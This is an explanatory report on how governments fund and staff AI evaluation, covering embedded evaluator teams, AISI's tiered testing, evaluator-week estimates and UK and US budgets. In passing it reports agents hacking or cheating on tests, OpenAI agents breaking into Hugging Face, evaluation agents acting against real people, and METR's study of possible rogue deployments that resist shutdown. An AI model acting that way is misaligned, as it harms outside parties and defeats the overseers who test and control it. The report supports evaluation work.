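# Government funding for embedded AI evaluation teams and the capacity needed to keep pace with frontier development

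## What is an embedded evaluation team?

An embedded evaluation team is a group of outside evaluators who work inside an AI company for weeks or months, with access to its internal systems and staff. Bank regulators have long done something similar by placing examiners in the offices of large banks. In AI, the practice dates from the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, gave desks to a first team and its rival OpenAI signed agreements with several outside assessors. Anthropic's evaluators use the company's money or their own. Government-funded teams are still only a proposal, and judging it requires knowing what governments already do without them.

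Embedded evaluation teams test frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The makers of these models are called frontier developers. A single general-purpose model may draft contracts, write software and explain laboratory methods. Its developer does not build in each of these abilities separately, so the way to find out what the model can do is to test it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards and its developer's practices work. An evaluation body is any organisation, public or private, that evaluates models it did not build.

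### One test, from arrival to report

The British government's AI Security Institute described its testing method in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it wrote before February 2025. Parts of the method were still being piloted, but the order of the steps is a fair guide to how a test runs.

The evaluators start work before the model arrives. They decide which harms to look for, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. They then trace the steps by which a model could contribute to each harm and write tests for those steps. They also run the tests on models already on the market, and sometimes on people, because a score means little without a comparison.

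The developer then gives the team access to the new model, often as a checkpoint, which is a version saved at some point in training. Evaluation before public release is called pre-deployment testing, and the developer's launch date limits the time available for it. The AI Security Institute named these tight timelines as a key challenge. It responded by testing in three tiers and keeping the slow, expensive ones for models that looked worrying in the quick one.

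The first tier is mostly automated. The model answers sets of questions, and a second language model, calibrated against human experts' scores, grades the answers using rubrics that experts wrote. The model also attempts longer tasks as an agent, with evaluators connecting it to tools and letting it act over many steps. In one common format, borrowed from hacking contests, the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. The tests take a few days, and the whole tier takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and a write-up.

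If the new model found twice as many flags as any earlier one, that would trigger the second tier, which is one to two weeks of largely manual work. Much of it is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Evaluators reword the prompts, build better tools around the model, train it further on similar tasks, and look for ways around the safeguards that make it refuse. They tune the model on one set of tasks and score it on another so that they don't overstate what it can do. Understating its ability is harder to rule out. The institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit the most that a determined user might get out of a model.

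If the second tier confirms the jump, specialists carry out full red-teaming in the third, trying to get dangerous help from the model. This tier can also include a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search. The third tier can take several weeks, so testing a model through all three in sequence could take more than a month. The natural unit for this work is the evaluator-week, one evaluator's work for one week, so four people working for five weeks is twenty evaluator-weeks.

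The evaluation ends with a report, which gives the developer feedback it can use to strengthen its safeguards and the government a picture of the risk. The report does not certify that the system is safe, because the institute thought the science too young for an outside test to establish that. How much the public learns depends on publication rights, which set what an evaluator may publish and who may remove what from it. For example, the California non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR did the work unpaid, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. The summary covered whether the model could speed up AI research. It expressly excluded the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour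 follows the goals and limits its makers intended.

### Institute, consortium and embedded team

People who call for "independent evaluation" may have any of three arrangements in mind, and the differences decide what the evaluators can find out.

Evaluators at a government institute are state employees who test models from the institute's own offices. They see the model's answers and its behavior on tasks, plus any documents the developer chooses to share. They can also use national security information to design tests, which few private testers could do.

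An external consortium is a group of universities, non-profits and firms that a public body coordinates or funds, such as the one that NIST, the US standards agency, has convened. Each member employs its own staff, who evaluate models from outside the developer. Membership alone gives these researchers no special access, so unless a developer grants more, they have much the same access to a model as a paying customer.

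An embedded evaluation team works inside an AI developer but is employed by an outside organization, so far either a non-profit or a consulting firm. Developers usually promise the team roughly the same access to systems, documents and staff that their own risk assessment employees have. In Anthropic's description, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, evaluators watch models "take shape in training", follow the decisions behind them and talk to the people who made those decisions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the first team to get such access at Anthropic consisted of six METR employees, who had company hardware and office space.

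METR had also reviewed Anthropic's work from outside. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had access to a copy with five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Even with this access, which is generous for an outside review, reviewers learn about the things they knew to ask about, from documents the company selected. An evaluator who works inside the company and can use its systems may find things nobody mentioned.

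Timing is another reason to place evaluators inside a developer. Developers use their models within the company, often before public release, and this internal deployment can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI later found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. An outside evaluator who tested only the public product, however carefully, could have seen a system far less prone to this behavior than the one that broke into Hugging Face.

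Evaluators do not necessarily have to work inside a developer's offices, since a developer could give a government institute its internal models and training records to study off-site. Evaluators who do work at the developer also need not have a private employer. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic defended embedding by comparing it to bank examination, in which regulators send examiners into large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admitted that the comparison is imperfect, and one difference is that bank examiners answer to a public authority, while Anthropic's evaluators do not. Where evaluators work and who pays them are separate choices, and the banking arrangement, in which publicly paid examiners work inside private companies, has not yet been tried in AI.

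### The two public institutes

Britain's institute began as a small taskforce that the government set up in 2023 to study foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The technology investor Ian Hogarth led it. In November of that year, around the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute hired quickly, signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart and began to test models before release. On 14 February 2025 it changed its name to the AI Security Institute, which has the same abbreviation, AISI.

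The American body has changed its name twice and its director more often than that. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and housed it in NIST. Under President Biden, leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change matches an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directed the government to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows.

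By then, CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget about one-eighth the size of AISI's, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration had hired one director in April 2026 and fired him within days; his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An executive order of June 2026 also gave another agency, the National Security Agency, a central role in a new voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to new models, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

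### The pledges of September 2026

Embedding became a live proposal on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing AI development. Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had changed his mind about pace: AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents going after targets that nobody had set them. He proposed embedding as the first step, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. Anthropic committed at once to embedding, the only one of the three steps that does not depend on other parties.

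That first step is to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifiability. His reasoning is sound, because outsiders cannot observe whether a company has kept a promise to slow down or add safeguards, and rivals have little reason to match a promise they cannot check. As quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said that embedded evaluators could check a company's conduct "at the level of nuts and bolts". He also called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

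Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day, agreeing on the need to pace the frontier and saying that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", which does not commit xAI to any action. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* correctly cautions that neither reply endorsed the whole plan, though Altman's adopted its first step.

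Seventeen days later came the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that President Trump signed with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing, as did Amazon's founder, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

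- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes what is wrong;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that makes its own assessment of whether they work;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the reports.

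The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, but the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

The Accord's third layer differs from Amodei's first step, though the two are easy to confuse. Under the Accord, auditors judge whether controls operate as intended. The clause doesn't specify a level of access or length of stay, so an accounting firm that visited once a year might satisfy it. Amodei's evaluators stay at the company and look at how it trains its models. The difference soon mattered, when OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November and presented them as meeting its commitments under the Accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors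 but noticed that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's pledge, and argued that the agreements fell short of employee-level access. Amodei's November essay outlining possible legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also lists "testing and auditing" and "embedded evaluators" as separate principles among its five.

None of the September commitments provides public money. Amodei and Altman could commit only their own companies. Trump was the only signatory who could speak for the federal government, but all four layers of the Accord are duties of the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord also did not create a government-appointed auditor, which would have needed funding. On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety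 evaluation*, Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly for now because the work was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". This was a request to governments, and the Accord that Trump signed eleven days later did not meet it.

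## How much evaluation work do frontier releases create?

The cost that Anthropic wants governments to share depends on how much testing there is to do, and therefore on how often new models come out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score for general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of lead by June 2026. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. AISI's three tiers of testing could take more than a month if run in sequence, so a team that ran all three on every leading model would finish testing one shortly before the next arrived.

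The count exaggerates the pace a little. Epoch AI treats any rise in the score as a new lead, even one within the margin of error, and some changes happened inside one company, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini in the lead. But the count leaves out every model that failed to set a record, and evaluators can't ignore those. According to Epoch AI's data, five American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) released at least a dozen new models in the first half of 2026, not counting the smallest versions. Chinese developers released nearly as many. Two of the American models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, came out on the same day.

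### Releases that arrive together

September 2026 brought at least seven major releases or announcements. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported three more on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. An evaluation body that wanted two weeks with each of the first three models before launch would have had to test them all in the second half of August.

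AISI was badly placed for such a month. In August, AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, put several teams to work on security, and could resume most testing only around 1 October. Meanwhile, the White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and notes that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Government evaluators may therefore have no new models to test for weeks, and then face a backlog.

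Even with access, evaluators can have very little time before launch. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median run as 15.4 hours. AISI completed twelve runs in the four days, so some must have run at the same time. The older GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 42.6 hours, could have completed only about two runs in four days if they ran one after another. AISI published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the release. The four days cover only this test, and AISI may have had the model for longer to do others.

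The AI Security Institute reduces the time pressure by preparing in advance, including drafting its report of results before it connects to a new model. It has also considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier version that closely resembles the one the developer will release. This would give it more time for testing, but the institute had no settled way to decide how close the resemblance must be.

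The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is an average of about sixteen a year since the government announced the centre two and a half years earlier. The total includes tests done before and after release, and it doesn't show how thorough each one was or how many separate models it covers. CAISI announced the figure alongside new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which will add to its workload. AISI's early account of its methods lists published results for four models and several pre-deployment tests, but it dates from before February 2025, when testing a model took less work.

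### Why each model takes more work

Agents take longer to test than chatbots because they may work on a single task for days rather than answer in seconds. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's main suite would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer, so the suite is of little use for measuring models that can handle longer work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents finishing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, at least where progress is easy to check. METR and Epoch AI built a harder benchmark, MirrorCode, in which a model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), they let models work on it for weeks at a time, and the best one scored 56%. Hiring more people would not make a test that long fit into a four-day window.

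Evaluators also have to check runs that appear successful. METR found that in some of these runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the test or cheated in another way. A score alone won't show this, so someone has to read the record of what the agent did, and longer runs leave longer records. Testing agents also takes security work that question-and-answer tests didn't require. After its August incident, AISI tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they run.

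The number of things to test has also grown. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a harmful request at first and comply after the user rephrases it several times, so evaluators have to test whole conversations. Many tests also need at least two versions of the model. Developers often give NIST's evaluators a version with weaker safeguards or none, which shows what the model can do. The version with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary user can get from it.

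A single risk area may require several sets of tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, used three for cyberattacks alone: short, well-defined problems; complete attacks from planning to execution; and searches for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 short problems at least once, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement in the next model. The tests on real systems still leave room, since the model succeeded on 39% of the "hard" challenges and solved none of the "elite" ones.

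Evaluators call this saturating, or exhausting, a test. Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, lasted less than a day. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps and left no deliberate way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. The work took five months, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through. "It was solved the first time we used it," AISI said, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.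 Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

The result is weaker evidence about real companies than those quotations suggest. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the network had no human defenders. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start, so the range might have held for longer if it had worked as designed. The fault adds to AISI's workload, however, because its staff have to repair the range as well as make it harder. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will isolate the network better and test models from two starting positions, one outside the network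 and one inside.

Although exhausted, the Zero Energy range can still separate models that have reached this level from those that haven't, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed it on every attempt. AISI could use it to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By AISI's measurements, the best open-weight models in June 2026 trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

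### How many evaluators would it take?

A simple formula turns releases into staff:

N = (L × w) / (h × u)

The numerator is the year's testing, measured in evaluator-weeks, and the denominator is the weeks of testing one person can do in a year. All four values below are assumptions chosen to show how the formula works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value | Why this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | releases to test in a year | 30 | about 24 a year from the five American developers, plus a few Chinese models |
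| w | evaluator-weeks per release | 40 | eight people for five weeks, roughly the length of AISI's three tiers in sequence |
| h | working weeks per person per year | 44 | 52 weeks less leave, public holidays and sickness |
| u | share of working time free for testing | 0.75 | leaves a quarter for building tests, training and administration |

Thirty releases at 40 evaluator-weeks each require 1,200 evaluator-weeks. One person supplies 33 evaluator-weeks (44 × 0.75), so the body needs about 36 evaluators. If the work per release doubles to 80 evaluator-weeks, it needs about 73 evaluators. Given how fast tasks are lengthening, a government that hired only 36 could be short of staff within a year or two.

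The assumed value of u may be too high. It leaves a quarter of the time of 36 people, about 400 evaluator-weeks a year, for training, administration and other work such as building test ranges. If five people had spent five months on Zero Energy, that one range, in a single risk area, would have used more than a quarter of this allowance. An incident like AISI's in August would use more of it. If u falls to a half, the same 30 releases need about 55 evaluators.

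The formula also spreads the work evenly over the year, but developers don't space their releases evenly. Three releases in the same week bring 120 evaluator-weeks of testing. If the developers allow four weeks for it, the body needs 40 people, each spending three-quarters of their time on testing. If they allow two weeks, it needs 80. Finishing even one model's 40 evaluator-weeks in four working days, the length of the GPT-6.2 Astra window, would take 50 people who did nothing else. Preparation and the use of proxies would lower these numbers, since some of the work can happen before the window opens. But a team just large enough for the average year has no spare capacity, so any work it can't finish in a month like September has to wait until a month with fewer releases.

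A public body could hire enough staff for the peaks and have them build tests in the quieter weeks. This probably isn't wasteful, though it looks expensive, because somebody has to build the tests anyway. The alternative is to test less, and there are two serious proposals for doing so.

### Reviewing the company instead of the model

METR (2025), a progress report, proposed assessing each developer as a whole, at regular intervals, for the risk that people lose control of its AI systems. METR carried out a first round with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 and published the result on 19 May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then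 wrote the public report after the companies had approved the non-public information it could disclose.

METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to find out what the agents could do, and records of past incidents to judge whether they might try something harmful. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

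Periodic review could save a lot of work. Two rounds a year with four companies would make eight reviews. In the example above, 30 releases require 1,200 evaluator-weeks, or 40 each. The same total would allow 150 for each review. METR considers periodic review much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at its public launch, and it is probably right. A company's agents can do harm before any release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and the monitoring that should catch them is company-wide, so there is little point in re-examining it for every model.

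Periodic review is much weaker at catching changes between rounds. METR's assessment window closed on 16 March, nine weeks before the report came out. By publication day, all four companies had released new models: Muse Spark from Meta, Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and, that same day, Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google. METR had studied internal models, perhaps including some of these, so its findings were more current than the dates suggest. But it expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down in the coming months, and it had only tentatively planned another round for late 2026. Between those two rounds, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got through Zero Energy, to GPT-6 Astra, which got through it on every completed run, and anyone relying on the reviews alone would have missed that jump as it happened.

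METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report came with the same delay. Anthropic had argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. On 8 May METR (2026) published its finding that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. By then Opus 4.6 had been on the market for three months and Anthropic had released its successor, so the criticism came too late to affect the launch, though it could improve the next report.

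The first round also depended on the companies' goodwill. Unlike in some of METR's earlier arrangements, they had no right to approve the public report. But any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, and they could redact or anonymise non-public details. METR admitted that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its decisions. A government with legal powers could prevent companies from withdrawing silently, but it would find the nine weeks harder to eliminate because it too would have to check its findings and agree on what to disclose.

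### Testing only the models that add risk

The other way to save work is to skip models that add nothing new. AISI already does some of this through its tiers. In its first year, it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide. An evaluation body that tested only the models that took the lead on Epoch AI's index would have tested 17 in the 28 months to June 2026, or about seven a year. At 40 evaluator-weeks each, the formula gives nine evaluators instead of 36.

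Nine is too low, because a general index doesn't measure danger. A model can be mediocre overall and unusually good at one harmful task. A model that lags the leaders can also matter a great deal if its weights are open, since users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre expects the abilities that the two Astra models showed on Zero Energy to reach open-weight models during 2027. The first such model may set no records, but it will make those abilities available to many more people. The rule would also miss changes to models that are already released. The AI Security Institute lists web search, longer memory for documents and access to further training among the additions that might justify a new test, and none of these requires a new release.

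The idea is also circular, because evaluators have to test a model to find out whether it adds risk. A quick test can miss a danger that a slower one would find, and the institute called it an open question how often its lower tiers miss such dangers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri are right that any shift away from pre-release testing would free capacity at AISI, but AISI would still need enough of the freed staff to give every model a quick test.

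The two savings work best together. For example, a body could give each of the 30 releases a quick test of eight evaluator-weeks, spend 80 more on each of the seven most worrying ones, and carry out eight company reviews a year at 50 evaluator-weeks each. These figures are again assumptions, but together they come to 1,200 evaluator-weeks, the same as 30 identical tests. The same 36 evaluators could study the most worrying models twice as deeply and review the companies too. They would also cope better with a month like September. Quick tests of three models in a two-week window would take 16 people, compared with 80 for three full tests. Deep tests could follow for any model that needed them, if the developer was willing to wait.

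## What do governments spend on evaluation today?

Government budgets for AI evaluation are small and easy to misread. They determine whether a government can pay for 36 evaluators, or for the 80 it might need during a busy two weeks. Britain plans to spend £60 million a year on AISI, and the United States gives CAISI $10 million. Larger figures circulate for both because people combine money granted by a legislature, a loan, an amount announced by a minister, and amounts that appear only in a bill.

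The British figures in the table come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), which runs AISI, and from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The American figures come from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The dollar conversions use $1.34 to the pound, the rate used for the figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

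| Body | Total and period | Per year | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66m, 2025/26 | £66m ($89m) | budgeted | DSIT |
| AISI | £240m, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m ($81m) | planned | DSIT |
| AISI | additional £120m, no period stated | £30m ($40m) if spread over the same four years | announced | HM Treasury |
| CAISI | $10m, fiscal 2026 | $10m | appropriated | FedScoop |
| CAISI | $10m over two years | $5m | lent | Transformer |
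| CAISI | $20m a year under H.R. 9363 | $20m | proposed in a bill | FedScoop |
| CAISI | about $100m a year | $100m | one congressman's estimate | FedScoop |

The EU AI Office's budget would be hard to compare with these figures. The office enforces the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, as well as arranging tests, so its total budget would overstate what it spends on evaluation.

### The American appropriation and the loan

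Congress gave CAISI $10 million a year for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, which ran from October 2023 to September 2026. GPT-4 was still the leading model when that period began, and OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra by the time it ended. Inflation reduced what the flat appropriation could buy.

The higher count of about $15 million includes a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal agencies' computer systems and generally requires agencies to repay some or all of the money. CAISI borrowed $10 million to use over two years, and Transformer adds half of that to the appropriation. The total is a fair measure of what the centre could spend in 2026, but a poor guide to what it can sustain. Repaying the full $10 million out of a level appropriation would use up a whole year's funding. Even on easier terms, the extra $5 million a year stops after two years, so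 the loan is better suited to a single large purchase, such as computing equipment, than to salaries.

CAISI's $10 million may also understate what the federal government spends on evaluation. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) reports that the money was part of a $55 million allocation for AI at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The other $45 million was for research that includes red-teaming and model evaluation. It is unclear how much of this helps CAISI, partly because Almeida credits some of the work to the "AI Safety Institute", a name CAISI had dropped the year before. The National Security Agency presumably also pays for its own testing of new models.

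### What H.R. 9363 would change

In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte. The bill would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year.

If H.R. 9363 passed, the centre would still need a separate appropriation to receive the $20 million, because Congress normally spends money in two steps. An authorising law sets up a body or programme, gives it duties and often names a sum that Congress may later spend on it. An appropriations law then allows the body to draw the money. Congress can appropriate less than it has authorised, or nothing. It can also fund a body whose duties appear in no statute, as it has done with CAISI, which has received $10 million for three consecutive years. Congress could therefore double the centre's budget without passing the bill, but the bill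 would make the centre harder to abolish and give appropriators a funding target.

Obernolte thinks the figure is too low. At a hearing in July 2026 he said that the resources the centre needs "will be closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told him at the same hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", mainly to recruit. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money, according to ABC News.

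Accounts differ on why the $100 million never made it into the bill. FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered an amendment for that amount during the committee's session and then withdrew it, saying it wasn't yet possible to know exactly what CAISI would need. Two people familiar with the discussions told Transformer that a procedural rule had stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Under this rule, a bill cannot give an agency more than the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million.

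Both versions could be true. Members of Congress sometimes propose an amendment they know cannot pass, to put a number on the record, and withdraw it before a vote. The ceiling would also explain why the bill provides exactly $20 million. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the larger sum, so opposition inside the committee does not seem to have been the obstacle. But Obernolte's stated reason also deserves some weight, because he was asking for ten times the current appropriation and the right amount depends on duties that Congress has not settled. The Great American AI Act, a much broader bill that he drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors of AI models. They had not introduced it by the summer, and Transformer gave it almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

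By July, H.R. 9363 had got no further than the committee. It still needed votes in the full House and the Senate and the president's signature, and it will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends in January 2027. Appropriators would have to approve any funding separately. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, and on 8 November the Associated Press report in ABC News still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year.

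### Britain's settlement and the October Budget

In June 2025, the British government set its departments' budgets for several years in a Spending Review, which gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT plans to spend £60 million of this a year from April 2026 to March 2030.

The £240 million averages £60 million a year, a small cut from the £66 million AISI had in 2025/26. DSIT describes the money as funding to "maintain current operations", but if inflation runs at 2%, £60 million in the last year of the plan will buy what about £56.5 million buys in the first. AISI is also the smallest of the nine items in the department's research plans. It gets less than half as much as the National Measurement System, which keeps the country's units of measurement accurate.

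The £60 million is also uncertain. The department calls its figures a guide and has reserved the right to move money between years or away from programmes that do not deliver. Even so, AISI can plan for 2029, which is difficult for an American centre that depends on a new appropriation every year.

The settlement's main weakness is that it makes no allowance for growth in the work. If each release comes to need twice as many evaluator-weeks, £60 million will cover half as many releases.

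The Budget of October 2026 eased this problem. Four days before it, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI to pay for research, testing new systems and developing technical standards. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reported that the Chancellor, John Healey, included the sum in the Budget. The trade body techUK had asked for more AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury.

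The Treasury didn't say in its announcement how many years AISI's £120 million has to last, so the annual increase is uncertain. Spread over the four years of the existing plan, the money would raise the institute's budget by half, to £90 million a year. If it starts in April 2027 and runs to the end of the plan, it would add £40 million a year, for a budget of £100 million. There is some indirect support for the second reading, because HM Treasury used the same announcement to promise the AI Economics Institute, a separate research body, £23 million "over the next three years". Spending the whole £120 million in one year would triple AISI's budget to £180 million, which seems unlikely because the institute would then have to shrink again. A range of £90 million to £100 million a year is the sensible assumption until the government publishes a yearly breakdown.

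A budget that is 50% larger will not necessarily pay for 50% more tests, because some of the new money will go on new duties. In October ministers asked AISI to work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Around the start of December the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also committed it to publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. AISI was already rebuilding its security after the August incident.

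### Money that is not for evaluation

AISI's £120 million is 29% of the government's new spending on "AI security", which techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts at more than £415 million. The largest item, £165 million, is for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £100 million will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million will strengthen surveillance and develop medical countermeasures against dangerous pathogens. The initiative aims to protect people from diseases, including any that an AI model helped someone to create, but it does not test whether a model can give such help, which remains AISI's job.

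The other two items, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, will fund the use of AI to defend British computer systems. This work may need AISI's findings about attacking models, but it will not produce evaluations of new models.

The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security (2026). This money is separate from AISI's £120 million and is not among the items techUK lists. The unit will act after an incident, while AISI tries to find dangers before a model is released. The unit's investigations could still help AISI, because when an agent escapes its controls, evaluators should test whether the next model can escape the same way.

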